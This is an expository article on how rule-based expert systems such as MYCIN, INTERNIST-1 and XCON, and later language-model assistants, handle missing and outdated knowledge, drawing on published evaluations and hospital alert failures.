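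Two other features of OPS5 let rules treat missing information as a definite value. First, an unfilled field has the value `nil`. The condition `^color <> red` matches any value except red, including `nil`, so it matches a block whose colour nobody recorded. The condition has no minus sign, and a programmer could easily overlook this behaviour.

Second, Forgy warns that OPS5 does little error checking and lets programmers use an attribute with a class they did not declare it for. If another rule stored the cable's drive under an attribute other than `connects`, the negated condition would not match the cable, even though the cable was in working memory. OPS5 would give no error message, and the program would add another cable.

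The interpreter also halts when no rule's conditions hold, either because the task is finished or because nobody wrote a rule for the case. Programmers could distinguish the two by ending a finished task with an explicit `halt` action.

### A default that the law itself sets

Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) adopted the closed-world assumption by name in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into rules in July and August 1983, without expert legal help.

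For most of the Act the assumption worked well, especially for exceptions. One section made certain people British citizens on the day the Act came into force, and a separate subsection excluded some of them. If the program could not show that the exclusion applied to someone, it assumed that it did not. Sergot and colleagues thought this natural, but warned that the assumption would be unsafe if people could acquire citizenship in ways outside the Act, since it is notoriously hard to find every legal provision that might bear on a case.

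The closed-world assumption failed on a subsection about abandoned babies. The law treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as born there to a parent who was a British citizen or settled in the country, "unless the contrary is shown". Officials who know nothing about the parents must therefore reach the conclusion that favours the child.

A first version of the rule required, among other things, that it is not the case that the child was not born to a qualifying parent. If both "nots" use negation as failure, the program evaluates this condition as follows for a baby whose parents are unknown.

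1. It tries to prove that the baby has a qualifying parent. It knows of no parents, so the attempt fails.
2. Because the attempt failed, it concludes that the baby was not born to a qualifying parent.
3. The rule required that this could not be shown. The program has just shown it, so the rule fails.
4. The program does not conclude that the baby is a British citizen.

This is the opposite of what the Act intends, because the program treated its own lack of information as proof of "the contrary". Treating both "nots" as ordinary logical negation does not fix this, because they then cancel out and the rule requires proof that the baby has a qualifying parent.

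Sergot and colleagues solved the problem by stating what would count as showing the contrary. Someone has to identify both the father and the mother and show that neither qualifies. If either parent is unknown, nobody can show this, and the baby is a citizen. The program asks its user about the parents' citizenship and settlement only after both parents have been identified.

A different problem arises when a child is born in the United Kingdom to known parents whose immigration papers are lost. The ordinary rule makes the child a citizen if at least one parent was a citizen or settled at the time of the birth, and it contains no phrase like "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody can establish that either parent was settled, the proof fails, and the closed-world assumption turns that failure into "not a citizen". This answer comes only from the missing papers, not from any provision in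 the rule, and it may be false. In the abandoned baby's case, the conclusion is legally correct as long as the parents remain unknown, whoever they are.

New information can overturn even a default set by law. If officials later identified the baby's parents and found that neither had qualified, the program would have to withdraw its conclusion. Sergot and colleagues remark that the drafters do not seem to have anticipated this, since the Act has no provision for it.

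The program asked its user for facts, so in practice many of its negative conclusions rested on more than a failed search. In a sample dialogue about a baby called Peter, it must establish that he has not ceased to be a citizen. It asks whether he has ever renounced his citizenship and whether he has ever been deprived of it, and the user answers "no" to both. The "not" in the rule then rests on the user's answers, which makes the closed-world assumption less risky, provided that the user knows the facts.

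The developers handled vague terms differently. The Act requires some applicants to be of good character but does not define the phrase. The program could assume that the condition held and include it in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character", instead of failing the condition or guessing. The user could then see which fact was unsettled. If MYCIN had worked this way, the physician in the earlier example would have read that the organism probably belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae if it was aerobic.

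### Asking MYCIN why a rule did not fire

MYCIN could not attach conditions to its conclusions in this way, but it kept a record that a physician could use to find many of its omissions. According to Scott and colleagues, the program stored every goal it had pursued, the rules it had tried for that goal, whether each rule had succeeded, and if not, why. One sample entry shows a rule that failed at its first condition.

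Physicians could type questions about this record in English, such as why MYCIN had not used a particular rule for an organism or why it had ruled out streptococcus. To explain why it had not reached a decision, the program looked for the rules that would have led to it and reported what had prevented their use. For the missing 0.48, this answer could point the physician to the condition about aerobic growth. If the laboratory result had since arrived, the physician could then correct an earlier answer with the CHANGE command.

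The record was much less useful to a physician who did not suspect an omission. The physician had to ask about a particular conclusion or rule and name the organism by its label in the program. A physician who had never thought of the Enterobacteriaceae had no reason to ask why they were missing.

Answers to direct questions could also hide the difference between evidence against a hypothesis and a lack of evidence for it. In another part of the sample consultation, a physician asks whether the organism is a streptococcus. MYCIN answers "No" and lists eight other candidates, from *E. coli* at 0.74 to *Salmonella* at 0.02. The reply does not show whether any rule had counted against streptococcus or whether none had counted in its favour, so a "No" based on a factor of −1 looks the same as one based on a factor of 0. The physician could ask a further question to find out.

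Users could not discover a missing rule by questioning MYCIN. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes the program's explanations as "entirely in terms of its rules and goals". If nobody had written a rule for a situation, the record contained no failed attempt to report. MYCIN also never asked about facts outside its 65 parameters, so its explanations could not reveal those omissions either. Shortliffe himself called it "a dubious assumption" that the parameters covered everything of clinical relevance.

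### Searching for rules that nobody wrote

Developers could look for missing rules before a system went into use. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe describe a program that did this in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a chapter based on a 1982 article. They tested it on ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised physicians at a Stanford cancer clinic on patients in trials of experimental treatments. They argued that testing on sample cases was not enough, because even hundreds of runs rarely guarantee that a knowledge base is free of errors.

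Their program groups the rules that determine the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one combination of drugs. For each group, it builds a table of all the possible combinations of values for the parameters in the rules' conditions, and marks which rules apply to each combination. If no rule applies to a combination, it reports that a rule may be missing.

In the example, the rules set the dose of the drug Cytoxan based on three facts: whether the patient's blood counts call for a lower dose, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it is the first cycle after significant radiation. Each fact has two possible values, so there are eight combinations. A default rule covers the four in which the blood counts are satisfactory. Of the four in which the blood counts call for a lower dose, one has two rules that duplicate each other, one has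 two rules that give contradictory doses, and two have no rule. For one of the two combinations without a rule, the program drafts a rule for a patient who is in the first cycle and has not just had radiation, and leaves the dose blank for the expert to fill in.

Suwa and colleagues ran the program periodically while building ONCOCIN, and it found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked, though they do not report how many. The specialists and engineers found the tables much easier to read than a list of separate rules, so the method also helped people see gaps themselves.

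The program used a closed-world assumption to find missing rules. It assumed that every combination of parameter values needed a rule, and it reported a gap wherever it found none. Some reports were false alarms. For instance, a table that combines sex with pregnancy has a row for pregnant men, which needs no rule. Only an expert could decide which gaps mattered, so the program displayed them all. One false alarm was useful because it showed the developers that several yes-or-no parameters were better represented as values of a single parameter.

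The method suited ONCOCIN partly because ONCOCIN treated all its values as certain, so exactly one row of a table applied to each patient. In a system like MYCIN, an organism could be identified as a rod with a certainty of 0.8 and also have some support for another shape, so several rows could apply at once. An earlier program, TEIRESIAS, checked MYCIN's rules differently. It summarised which parameters the existing rules for a conclusion typically used, and when someone added a new rule without one of them, it suggested the missing condition. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes a later program, CHECK, which also looked for missing rules and for clauses that no chain of reasoning could reach.

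TEIRESIAS and the ONCOCIN checker both measured completeness against the rules already written. The columns of an ONCOCIN table were the parameters that appeared in at least one existing rule. If the right dose of Cytoxan had also depended on the patient's kidney function, and no rule for that dose mentioned it, the table would have had no column for it. If an expert had then added both missing rules, the program would have reported the set as complete.

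## Cases the knowledge base did not cover

A completeness check based on a system's own rules cannot find a subject that none of those rules mention. McCarthy gives an example from MYCIN. If a physician tells the program that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The tetracycline would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were over.

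MYCIN leaves out the treatment for the diarrhoea. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the same lecture, McCarthy explains that while the antibiotic is killing the bacteria, the damaged intestines are losing fluids, which is likely to be fatal. MYCIN could not detect this problem because it could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. It also did not predict a treatment's effects. Its rules led from the physician's answers to a list of drugs, and the doctors who supplied those rules had considered the effects beforehand. Bobrow and colleagues make the more general point that MYCIN had no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatments cure diseases.

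The cholera advice was a silent omission. Tetracycline is a reasonable drug for the infection, and MYCIN's advice did not rule out other treatment. The program did flag some gaps by displaying "unrecognized response" when a physician typed the name of a bacterium outside its vocabulary. But the cholera bacterium was in its vocabulary, so the program processed the case like any other, even though the developers had built MYCIN for blood infections and meningitis.

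### Closed lists of diagnoses

A missing treatment leaves the program's advice incomplete, but a missing diagnosis can also make the program more confident in a wrong one. Many diagnostic programs compare a fixed list of diseases and assume that the patient has one of them. Suppose a program scores each disease by multiplying the fraction of patients who have it by the fraction of those who show this patient's findings. If 20% of patients have disease A, and 1% of those show the findings, A scores 0.002. B and C score 0.001 and 0.0005. The program then normalises the scores, dividing each by their total to get probabilities.

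| Candidate | Score | Probability with three diseases | Probability with "something else" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease A | 0.002 | 57% | 8.5% |
| Disease B | 0.001 | 29% | 4.3% |
| Disease C | 0.0005 | 14% | 2.1% |
| Something else | 0.02 | not considered | 85% |

The patient and the findings are the same in both columns. The 57% means only that A is the best of the three, but a physician could easily read it as the chance that the patient has A.

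The program could not have detected a poor fit from low scores alone. Any detailed set of findings is improbable, even in a patient with a common disease, so every score falls as the physician enters more data. The program also needs a score for "something else", which is hard to obtain because it depends on how often all the unlisted diseases together produce these findings.

In the early 1970s, F. T. de Dombal and colleagues at Leeds developed a program for acute abdominal pain that used this kind of calculation with seven possible diagnoses. One of the seven, "non-specific abdominal pain", was a partial catch-all, but the program still ranked the same seven for a patient with an unlisted disease. It did very well at Leeds, where its statistics came from. It was less accurate at some other hospitals, as one would expect if hospitals differ in how common the diseases are or how doctors record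 symptoms. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, cite it as useful in a limited area and add that nobody had successfully adapted such a program for more general use.

Their own program, INTERNIST-1, was meant to cover all of internal medicine. After 15 person-years of work, its knowledge base held over 500 disease profiles and about 3,550 possible findings.

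1. For every finding the physician entered, it retrieved all the diseases whose profiles included that finding.
2. It gave each disease points for the findings it explained. It subtracted points for expected findings that the patient did not have, and for findings that the disease left unexplained.
3. It took the disease with the highest score and grouped it with its competitors, meaning diseases that accounted for much the same findings. It assumed that this group was exhaustive.
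4. If the leading disease had no competitors, the program concluded that diagnosis at once. Otherwise it did so when the leader was at least 90 points ahead, and asked more questions when the lead was smaller.

The absolute score did not matter in step 4. Suppose disease A has 150 points and its only competitor, B, has 50. The physician now enters a finding of the highest importance that neither disease explains. Both diseases lose 40 points, leaving A with 110 and B with 10. The finding suggests that the patient has something else, but A is still 100 points ahead, so the program concludes that the patient has A.

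INTERNIST-1 had two safeguards. It kept unexplained findings and looked for another disease to explain them. When it could not choose between competing diagnoses, it displayed them all and stated that the question was unresolved. Neither safeguard could add a disease that was missing from the knowledge base. The program also could not undo a conclusion when later evidence contradicted it.

### Three tests of medical programs

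The evaluations of these programs differed in how they handled missing knowledge. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN entirely within its field. A physician who did not know the program's methods chose ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from hospital records, including at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial case. For each case, Yu and colleagues collected ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and one each from five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program.

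The raters found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN never failed to cover a treatable organism, whereas the other prescribers failed seven times, five of them in a single case of tuberculous meningitis. Yu and colleagues attribute the result partly to the program's thoroughness. They quote a medical maxim, "One has to think of the disease to recognize it", and point out that a rare disease stays in MYCIN once someone has added it. The program could also cope with some missing facts. In one case a purple rash was an important clue to the diagnosis, but MYCIN would have prescribed for the same organism without it, based on the patient's age and spinal fluid.

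On cases within its field, MYCIN left out less than several of the doctors, which is good evidence against the idea that a rule-based program must leave out more than a person does. But ten cases is a small sample, and all ten patients had the kind of disease the developers had prepared the program for. The test did not cover patients whose symptoms had some other cause. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces the optional instructions shown at the start of a consultation, and even these assume that the patient may have an infection.

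To evaluate INTERNIST-1, Miller and colleagues reviewed 42 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969, each with diagnoses that pathologists had confirmed or physicians had agreed on. They rejected 23 because the knowledge base lacked at least one major diagnosis. They estimated that the program knew 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. For a case with three major diagnoses, the chance that it knows them all is then at most 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, which is close to the 19 of 42 cases (45%) that remained.

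Those 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses. The table compares the program with the clinicians who treated the patients and with the experts who discussed the cases for the journal.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Treating clinicians | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses given | 11 | 13 | 13 |

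INTERNIST-1 found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, or 58%, but only in cases chosen so that all the answers were in its knowledge base. If it did equally well on every disease in the knowledge base, and the knowledge base covered 70–75% of cases, it would find about 41–44% of all major diagnoses. Miller and colleagues had a sound reason for rejecting the 23 cases with missing diagnoses, since they wanted to test the program's reasoning and it could not reach a diagnosis it did not have. But those cases would have shown whether the program left out the missing diagnosis or named a wrong disease instead. A physician could not have identified them by their difficulty, because the missing diagnoses were neither rarer nor more complex than the others.

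One case in the trial shows how a gap in the knowledge base can produce a false diagnosis. Something was pressing on the patient's stomach, but the program could not tell whether it was the pancreas or the liver. It diagnosed a liver tumour, but the patient had pancreatitis.

Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, tested the commercial programs Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR on 105 difficult cases of actual patients. Ten expert clinicians wrote the case summaries and listed the diagnoses they considered reasonable. The correct diagnosis appeared somewhere on a program's list in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. When the researchers counted only the first five or ten entries, the figure fell to about 35–45%, according to *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis*.

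This time the researchers included diseases that were missing from some programs' knowledge bases. *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Berner, Jackson and Algina, 1996), a follow-up analysis, found that all four programs were significantly more likely to list the correct diagnosis if it was in their knowledge base. The number of diagnoses a program suggested was unrelated to whether it found the correct one.

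On average, the programs also suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts had considered reasonable, and only 19–37% of the programs' suggestions were relevant. Yet each program added about two diagnoses per case that the experts judged relevant but had not thought of themselves. *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Kassirer, 1994), an editorial in the same issue of the journal, gave the programs a C.

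### Brittleness and Cyc

McCarthy called programs like MYCIN "brittle", meaning that they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually did not recognise their own limits. The second weakness makes the cholera advice dangerous. A program with only the first would be safe, because it could refer a cholera patient to someone else.

Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum offered an explanation in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). When people meet an unfamiliar case, they fall back on more general knowledge or reason by analogy from another subject, but expert systems had neither general knowledge nor other subjects to draw on. Lenat liked to illustrate this with a skin-disease program that would diagnose a rusty car with measles. Such a program has rules about reddish spots but no knowledge that cars do not catch diseases, and its list of diagnoses has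 no entry for something that is not a patient.

Their proposed solution was Cyc, a project that Lenat had started in 1984. Its staff wrote down everyday knowledge in logical form, mostly by hand, to capture what encyclopedia writers assume their readers already know, such as that people who have died stay dead. With enough knowledge of this kind, a program could in principle reject a two-week treatment for a patient who will die within days, though someone would still have to enter the facts about cholera and fluid loss.

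Lenat worked on Cyc until his death in 2023. The project produced an enormous knowledge base and found some commercial customers, but it did not become a common foundation for expert systems. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, has called it a failure. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who are more sympathetic to its goal, pointed out in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained and could do. Because there is no test of Cyc comparable to those of MYCIN and INTERNIST-1, it is hard to judge how much brittleness it could have removed.

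### Leaving the rest to the physician

Many people who built expert systems thought it unnecessary to solve this problem first. McCarthy granted that MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense, provided that its user had it and understood the program's limits. A physician who read the cholera advice would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and look up how to treat it elsewhere. When an audience member asked about this, McCarthy replied, in *Common Sense Reasoning*, that the physician is supposed to supply the common sense, and that it was not clear whether MYCIN needed any of its own.

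Bobrow and colleagues went further, arguing that expert systems often succeed because of their narrow focus and advising developers to avoid tasks that depend mainly on common sense, which they called a "tar pit". Their example of a good division of labour is Pride, a program that helped Xerox engineers design the paper-feeding parts of copiers. Its developers assumed that some design knowledge would always be missing, so they built an assistant instead of an automatic designer. When a design broke a constraint and Pride's stored advice did not lead to an acceptable change, the program prompted the engineer for guidance.

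Pride could ask because it had detected a problem. MYCIN detected none in the cholera case, so the physician had to notice the missing treatment. That is reasonable to expect for cholera, because the treatment is common medical knowledge. It is less reasonable for the 23 cases that Miller and colleagues rejected, because a physician who consults a program about a difficult diagnosis may not know the disease that the program lacks.

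This defence is also in tension with the programs' purpose. Yu and colleagues thought MYCIN could be valuable to physicians with limited experience of particular infections, but those physicians are the least able to notice what it leaves out. Berner and colleagues recommended their four programs only for physicians who could pick out the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest. McCarthy found that some specialists would have accepted the sale of MYCIN to doctors if somebody kept it up to date, while others considered it unusable outside experiments because it had no information about its own limits. He suspected that the second opinion came partly from programmers' habit of assuming that users are idiots.

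*Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987) reports that few programs, if any, were actively consulting for physicians at that time.

### When the right answer is not among the options

Language models have no fixed list of diagnoses, but researchers can give them a list of answers and remove the right one. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from a medical benchmark and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. On those 68, the accuracy of all six models fell, by 9 to 38 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, fell from 63 correct answers to 57, while Llama-3.3-70B fell from 55 to 29.

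Bedi and colleagues take the drops as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. That may be part of the explanation, but medical exams also train people and models to pick the best available option. A model with this habit will choose a poor answer over "none". The sample was small, and the models date from early 2025 or earlier.

Newer models do better but still make the mistake. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, deleted the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions. They told the models to abstain if no option was valid, and that a wrong choice would lose points. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 11.6% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 20.7% of the time. The rates were almost as high, at 10.2% and 19.4%, on questions that the model had answered correctly in every earlier run, so lack of knowledge does not explain most of these errors.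 Unlike INTERNIST-1, which could not name a disease missing from its knowledge base, these models sometimes chose a wrong option even when they could solve the problem.

The instructions made a large difference. On questions GPT-5-mini had consistently solved, it chose a wrong option 23.5% of the time when the prompt mentioned only the penalty, and 12.8% when the prompt also mentioned that there might be no valid option. Changing the size of the penalty had almost no effect. The subject may matter too, since the same model chose a wrong option on 46.5% of the questions in a smaller set from mixed fields.

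Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, gave models several questions about a passage with one shared list of answers, then removed some of the correct answers. The prompt allowed the reply "none", but seven of the eight open-weight models still answered 87–100% of the questions that no longer had an answer. When the researchers used ordinary multiple-choice questions with "none of these" printed as an option, the rate fell to 10–56% across all eleven models, but ten of them declined more questions that did have an answer. For example, Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate of false answers fell from 28% to 12%, while its rate of wrongly declined questions rose from 14% to 27%. The models used little or no extended reasoning, so these figures may be worse than those for normal use.

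Models can also use a "none" option well. In *DialToM* (2026), a test of predicting how conversations develop, five models chose "none of the above" in 53–99% of cases where it was correct and at most 11% of cases where it was wrong.

In ordinary medical practice, the model has no list of options to choose from. It is under no pressure to pick a wrong option, but it also loses a good deal of help. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by an average of 31.3 percentage points across twelve models and 2,576 medical questions when the models had to produce the answer themselves. In *ROUNDS* (2026), the average accuracy of seven models on one set of dermatology cases fell from 79.7% with options to 44.3% without them.

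## Knowledge that goes out of date

A knowledge base that covers its field well when it is built can cover it badly a year later if nobody updates it. Suppose a timetable correctly lists an airline's Monday flights from Vancouver to Chicago, at 8:00 and 18:00, and the airline then moves the evening flight to 19:00. A closed-world system that still uses the old timetable will make two errors. It will list an 18:00 flight that no longer exists, and it will answer "no" to a traveller who asks whether there is one at 19:00.

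An open-world policy would change the second answer to "unknown" but would not correct the first, because the 18:00 flight is in the record. Adding or cancelling a flight causes only one error, because the old timetable either lacks the added flight or still lists the cancelled one.

The claim about the 18:00 flight is false, but the system took it from its source, the timetable, rather than fabricating it. A program that checks each claim in the answer against the timetable would therefore find no error.

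### Estimating how much is out of date

Let c be the share of facts that change in a year, and t the number of years by which the record lags behind the world. A fact has a probability of 1 − c of lasting one year unchanged and (1 − c)^t of lasting t years. The share of entries that are out of date is therefore

1 − (1 − c)^t.

If 40% of facts change each year and updates take six months to arrive, this gives 1 − 0.6^0.5, or about 23%.

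| Facts changing per year | One month behind | Six months behind | Two years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 40% | 4% | 23% | 64% |

Outdated entries make both "yes" and "no" answers less reliable. Suppose 500 of 1,000 candidate facts are true, and a source lists 475 of the true ones and nothing false. As in the earlier table, 4.8% of its "no" answers are wrong. Now suppose the source falls six months behind, and each fact that stops being true is replaced by another of the 1,000. About 107 of the 475 entries are now false, so 23% of the "yes" answers are wrong. The 525 candidates it does not list now include about 132 true facts (the 107 replacements and the 25 it lacked before), so 25% of the "no" answers are wrong too.

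The formula assumes that all facts are equally likely to change. If half of them never change and the other half change at 80% a year, the average rate is still 40%, but 28% are out of date after six months and only 48% after two years. The share out of date also depends on how updates arrive. If every change takes six months to reach the record, 23% of entries are out of date at any time. If somebody updates the whole record every six months, the share climbs from zero to 23% between updates and averages about 12%.

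### The cost of keeping XCON current

The 40% in this example is realistic for at least one expert system. XCON, which configured computer orders for Digital, had about 750 rules when researchers at Carnegie Mellon University delivered it in 1980. By 1987 it had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). That is about 60 rules a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so Digital was writing a successor in a new rule language, RIME.

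Polit describes how Digital learned to maintain XCON in *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside the company. Most of the engineers assigned to the work were not experts in AI, and none knew the program's rule language. They needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could take over. Digital later set up a training programme for people who would support such systems, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and warned that one without updates "will quickly become obsolete". Bobrow and colleagues estimated that turning the first prototype into Digital's product took over 50 person-years. In 1986 they judged that maintenance was still expensive but well worth the cost.

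Only part of this work was a response to changes in the products. Digital added 2,500 rules to the prototype, and Bobrow and colleagues attribute about 35% of them to new types of computer, roughly half to refining what the program already did, and about 15% to extending its task to matters such as the layout of cables. If the yearly changes divided in the same way, new products would change only about 14% of the knowledge each year, and a six-month lag would leave 7% of it out of date instead of 23%.

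AT&T had the same problem. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites Digital's estimate that 40–50% of XCON's product knowledge changed each year, and reports a similar rate for some of AT&T's telephone equipment. The timing was harder on the engineers than the rate, because the company changed its products on a schedule they did not control. The engineering drawings were the official source of product information, but staff had copied details from them into paper guides, spreadsheets and small programs, and these copies often went out of date. The new system replaced these copies with one knowledge base for sales, engineering and manufacturing, so people had to make each change only once.

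A program that configures equipment has the advantage that people tend to discover its errors. If the program lacks a new product, a salesperson can't place the order, and if it produces an invalid configuration, the factory can't assemble the equipment. A group at Digital sorted the resulting problem reports by cause, such as a wrong component description, a wrong rule or a missing rule, and a particular person was responsible for fixing each type.

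### Truth maintenance

Correcting an entry does not correct the conclusions a program has already drawn from it. Reiter's travel consultant, for example, had planned a whole trip from Palo Alto before it learned that the traveller would start from Los Angeles. In 1979 Jon Doyle, a researcher at MIT, described a general solution called a truth maintenance system. It runs alongside a reasoning program and stores the reasons for each of the program's beliefs. A reason can list statements the program must believe and statements it must not believe. The second list lets the system handle conclusions that rest on missing information.

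In the library example, the program believes that *Dracula* is available because *Dracula* is a book and the program does not believe it is out. Suppose the program has also decided to reserve *Dracula* for a reader because it is available. When a clerk records that the book is at the binder, the following happens.

1. The program now has a reason to believe that *Dracula* is out.
2. The reason for believing that it is available no longer holds, and there is no other, so the system withdraws that belief.
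3. The reservation depended on the book being available, so the system withdraws the reservation too.
4. Beliefs about other books did not depend on any of this, and they stay as they are.

AT&T's configurator offered a similar service, which let users who changed their minds retract one choice without losing the rest of their work.

Truth maintenance depends on somebody recording the change. If a librarian takes *Dracula* to the binder and no clerk records the move, the stored reasons stay the same and the program keeps offering the book. The system keeps its conclusions consistent with the record, but it cannot detect that the record no longer matches the world. It can also miss a change that somebody recorded in a different system, because it uses only the reasons it stores.

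### Medical alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, a change recorded in one system disabled a rule in another. The hospital's electronic patient records included rule-based alerts, which developed from the medical expert systems. The disabled rule concerned amiodarone, a heart drug that often disturbs the thyroid. If a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had a thyroid test in the past year, the rule prompted the physician to order one.

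*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) traces how this alert failed. In November 2009 the records system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule, which still checked for 40. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code in their records, so the alert still worked for them but not for patients who started later. Since the rule applied only after a year of treatment, the fault had no effect at first, and then the number of alerts fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. In February 2013 one of the researchers happened to use the alert in a demonstration, and it did not appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed it the next day.

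By then the fault had lasted more than three years. Wright and colleagues estimate from the alert's normal rate that it should have fired 33,293 times during that period, but it fired 23,519 times. The 9,774 missing alerts involved a smaller number of patients, because the same alert can fire several times for one patient. The outdated entry caused only omissions. The old code still identified the right drug, so the alerts that did appear were correct and gave physicians no reason to suspect a problem.

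The discovery led the researchers to plot how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired over the years, and they then investigated three more faults.

| Alert | Cause | How long the fault lasted | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test | New drug code, old rule | Over three years | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Accidental edit to the rule | 850 days | From the graphs, after the alert had resumed |
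| Many alerts at once | Software upgrade | A few days | Users complained |
| Antiplatelet drugs | Outside service lost its drug lists | 19 days | Users complained |

The lead alert failed because somebody had added two conditions to its rule, on the child's sex and smoking status, without specifying which values should match. The knowledge in the rule was not out of date. Such conditions were always false, so the rule never fired, and Wright and colleagues estimate that about 176,700 alerts failed to appear. Someone later removed the conditions. The engineers' log showed neither change, nor any other change to the rule since 2006, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

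The fault in the antiplatelet alert also began with missing data, but it had the opposite effect. The rule suggested a drug such as aspirin for patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. It relied on an outside service to recognise these drugs, and the service began to report that no drugs belonged to the class. The condition "not taking one" was then true of every patient, just as a negated condition in OPS5 is true when working memory contains no matching item. The alert fired 94,343 times in 19 days instead of the expected 24,751. Users began to report the problem almost immediately, but the hospital took weeks to find the cause.

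Missing data therefore stopped the thyroid rule's alerts, which depended on finding a drug in the record. It also caused false alarms from the antiplatelet rule, which issued an alert when no drug was found. Physicians reported the false alarms but not the missing alerts. Four faults at one hospital cannot establish how common either type is, but they support the idea that omissions last longer because users rarely notice them.

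A small survey suggests that other hospitals have such faults too. Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction of this kind, and 18 named changed codes or data fields as a contributing factor. User reports were the most common way of finding the faults, mentioned by 24 officers, so the survey probably undercounts silent failures. Wright and colleagues also do not consider the sample representative. A later study, *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018), found similar patterns across organisations and record systems, again including updates to code sets.

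Two of the 2016 study's recommendations address the silent cases. The first is to monitor how often each alert fires. An abrupt drop from hundreds a day to none is obvious on a graph, even though a physician cannot see that one alert is missing. A gradual decline, like that of the thyroid alert, is harder to spot. The second is to give the people who manage codes a tool that identifies every rule affected by a change. The tool would need a record of which rules depend on which codes, which would extend Doyle's idea across separate systems.

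### Old pages, new pages and both together

A retrieval system usually searches an index, a stored copy of documents prepared for fast lookup. The index may still contain a page whose content is no longer true, and it may not yet contain a new page. The index's delay adds to the publisher's, so if a publisher takes two months to revise a page and the index takes another month to copy the revision, t in the formula is three months.

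The index may also contain both the old and the new version of a page. Two versions that differ in one number match a question about equally well, so unless a developer includes the date in the retriever's ranking, the system may fetch either version or both. If it fetches both, the language model has to choose which to use. If the system can fetch only five passages and the index holds many old articles on the subject, it may miss the one new article.

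Journalists found outdated answers in a 2025 test of AI assistants. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, had journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries evaluate more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. According to the EBU (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious problems with sources, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. The 20% includes both invented details and outdated information, so it is not a rate for outdated answers alone.

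*News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) gives examples from the test, including some answers based on old pages. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked what NATO does, Copilot said that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It cited a 2023 CBC story accurately, but Sweden had joined in 2024, bringing the number to 32. The old article stated that Sweden was not a member, so this false "no" did not come from a missing entry. In another answer, Copilot relied on a BBC page from 2006 to describe a bird flu vaccine trial as under way in Oxford.

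Other answers were out of date even though the assistant had found current information. In May 2025, ChatGPT named Pope Francis as the current head of the Catholic Church, although he had died and the page it cited identified his successor, Leo XIV. heise online's *European Broadcasting Union* reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini repeatedly made the same mistake, and that outdated officeholders were a frequent error.

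The models probably relied on what they had learned about Pope Francis from years of training text instead of the retrieved page, though the journalists could not observe this directly. An expert system cannot make this kind of error, because replacing an entry in its knowledge base removes the old value. Updating a language model's documents, however, does not change what it learned in training.

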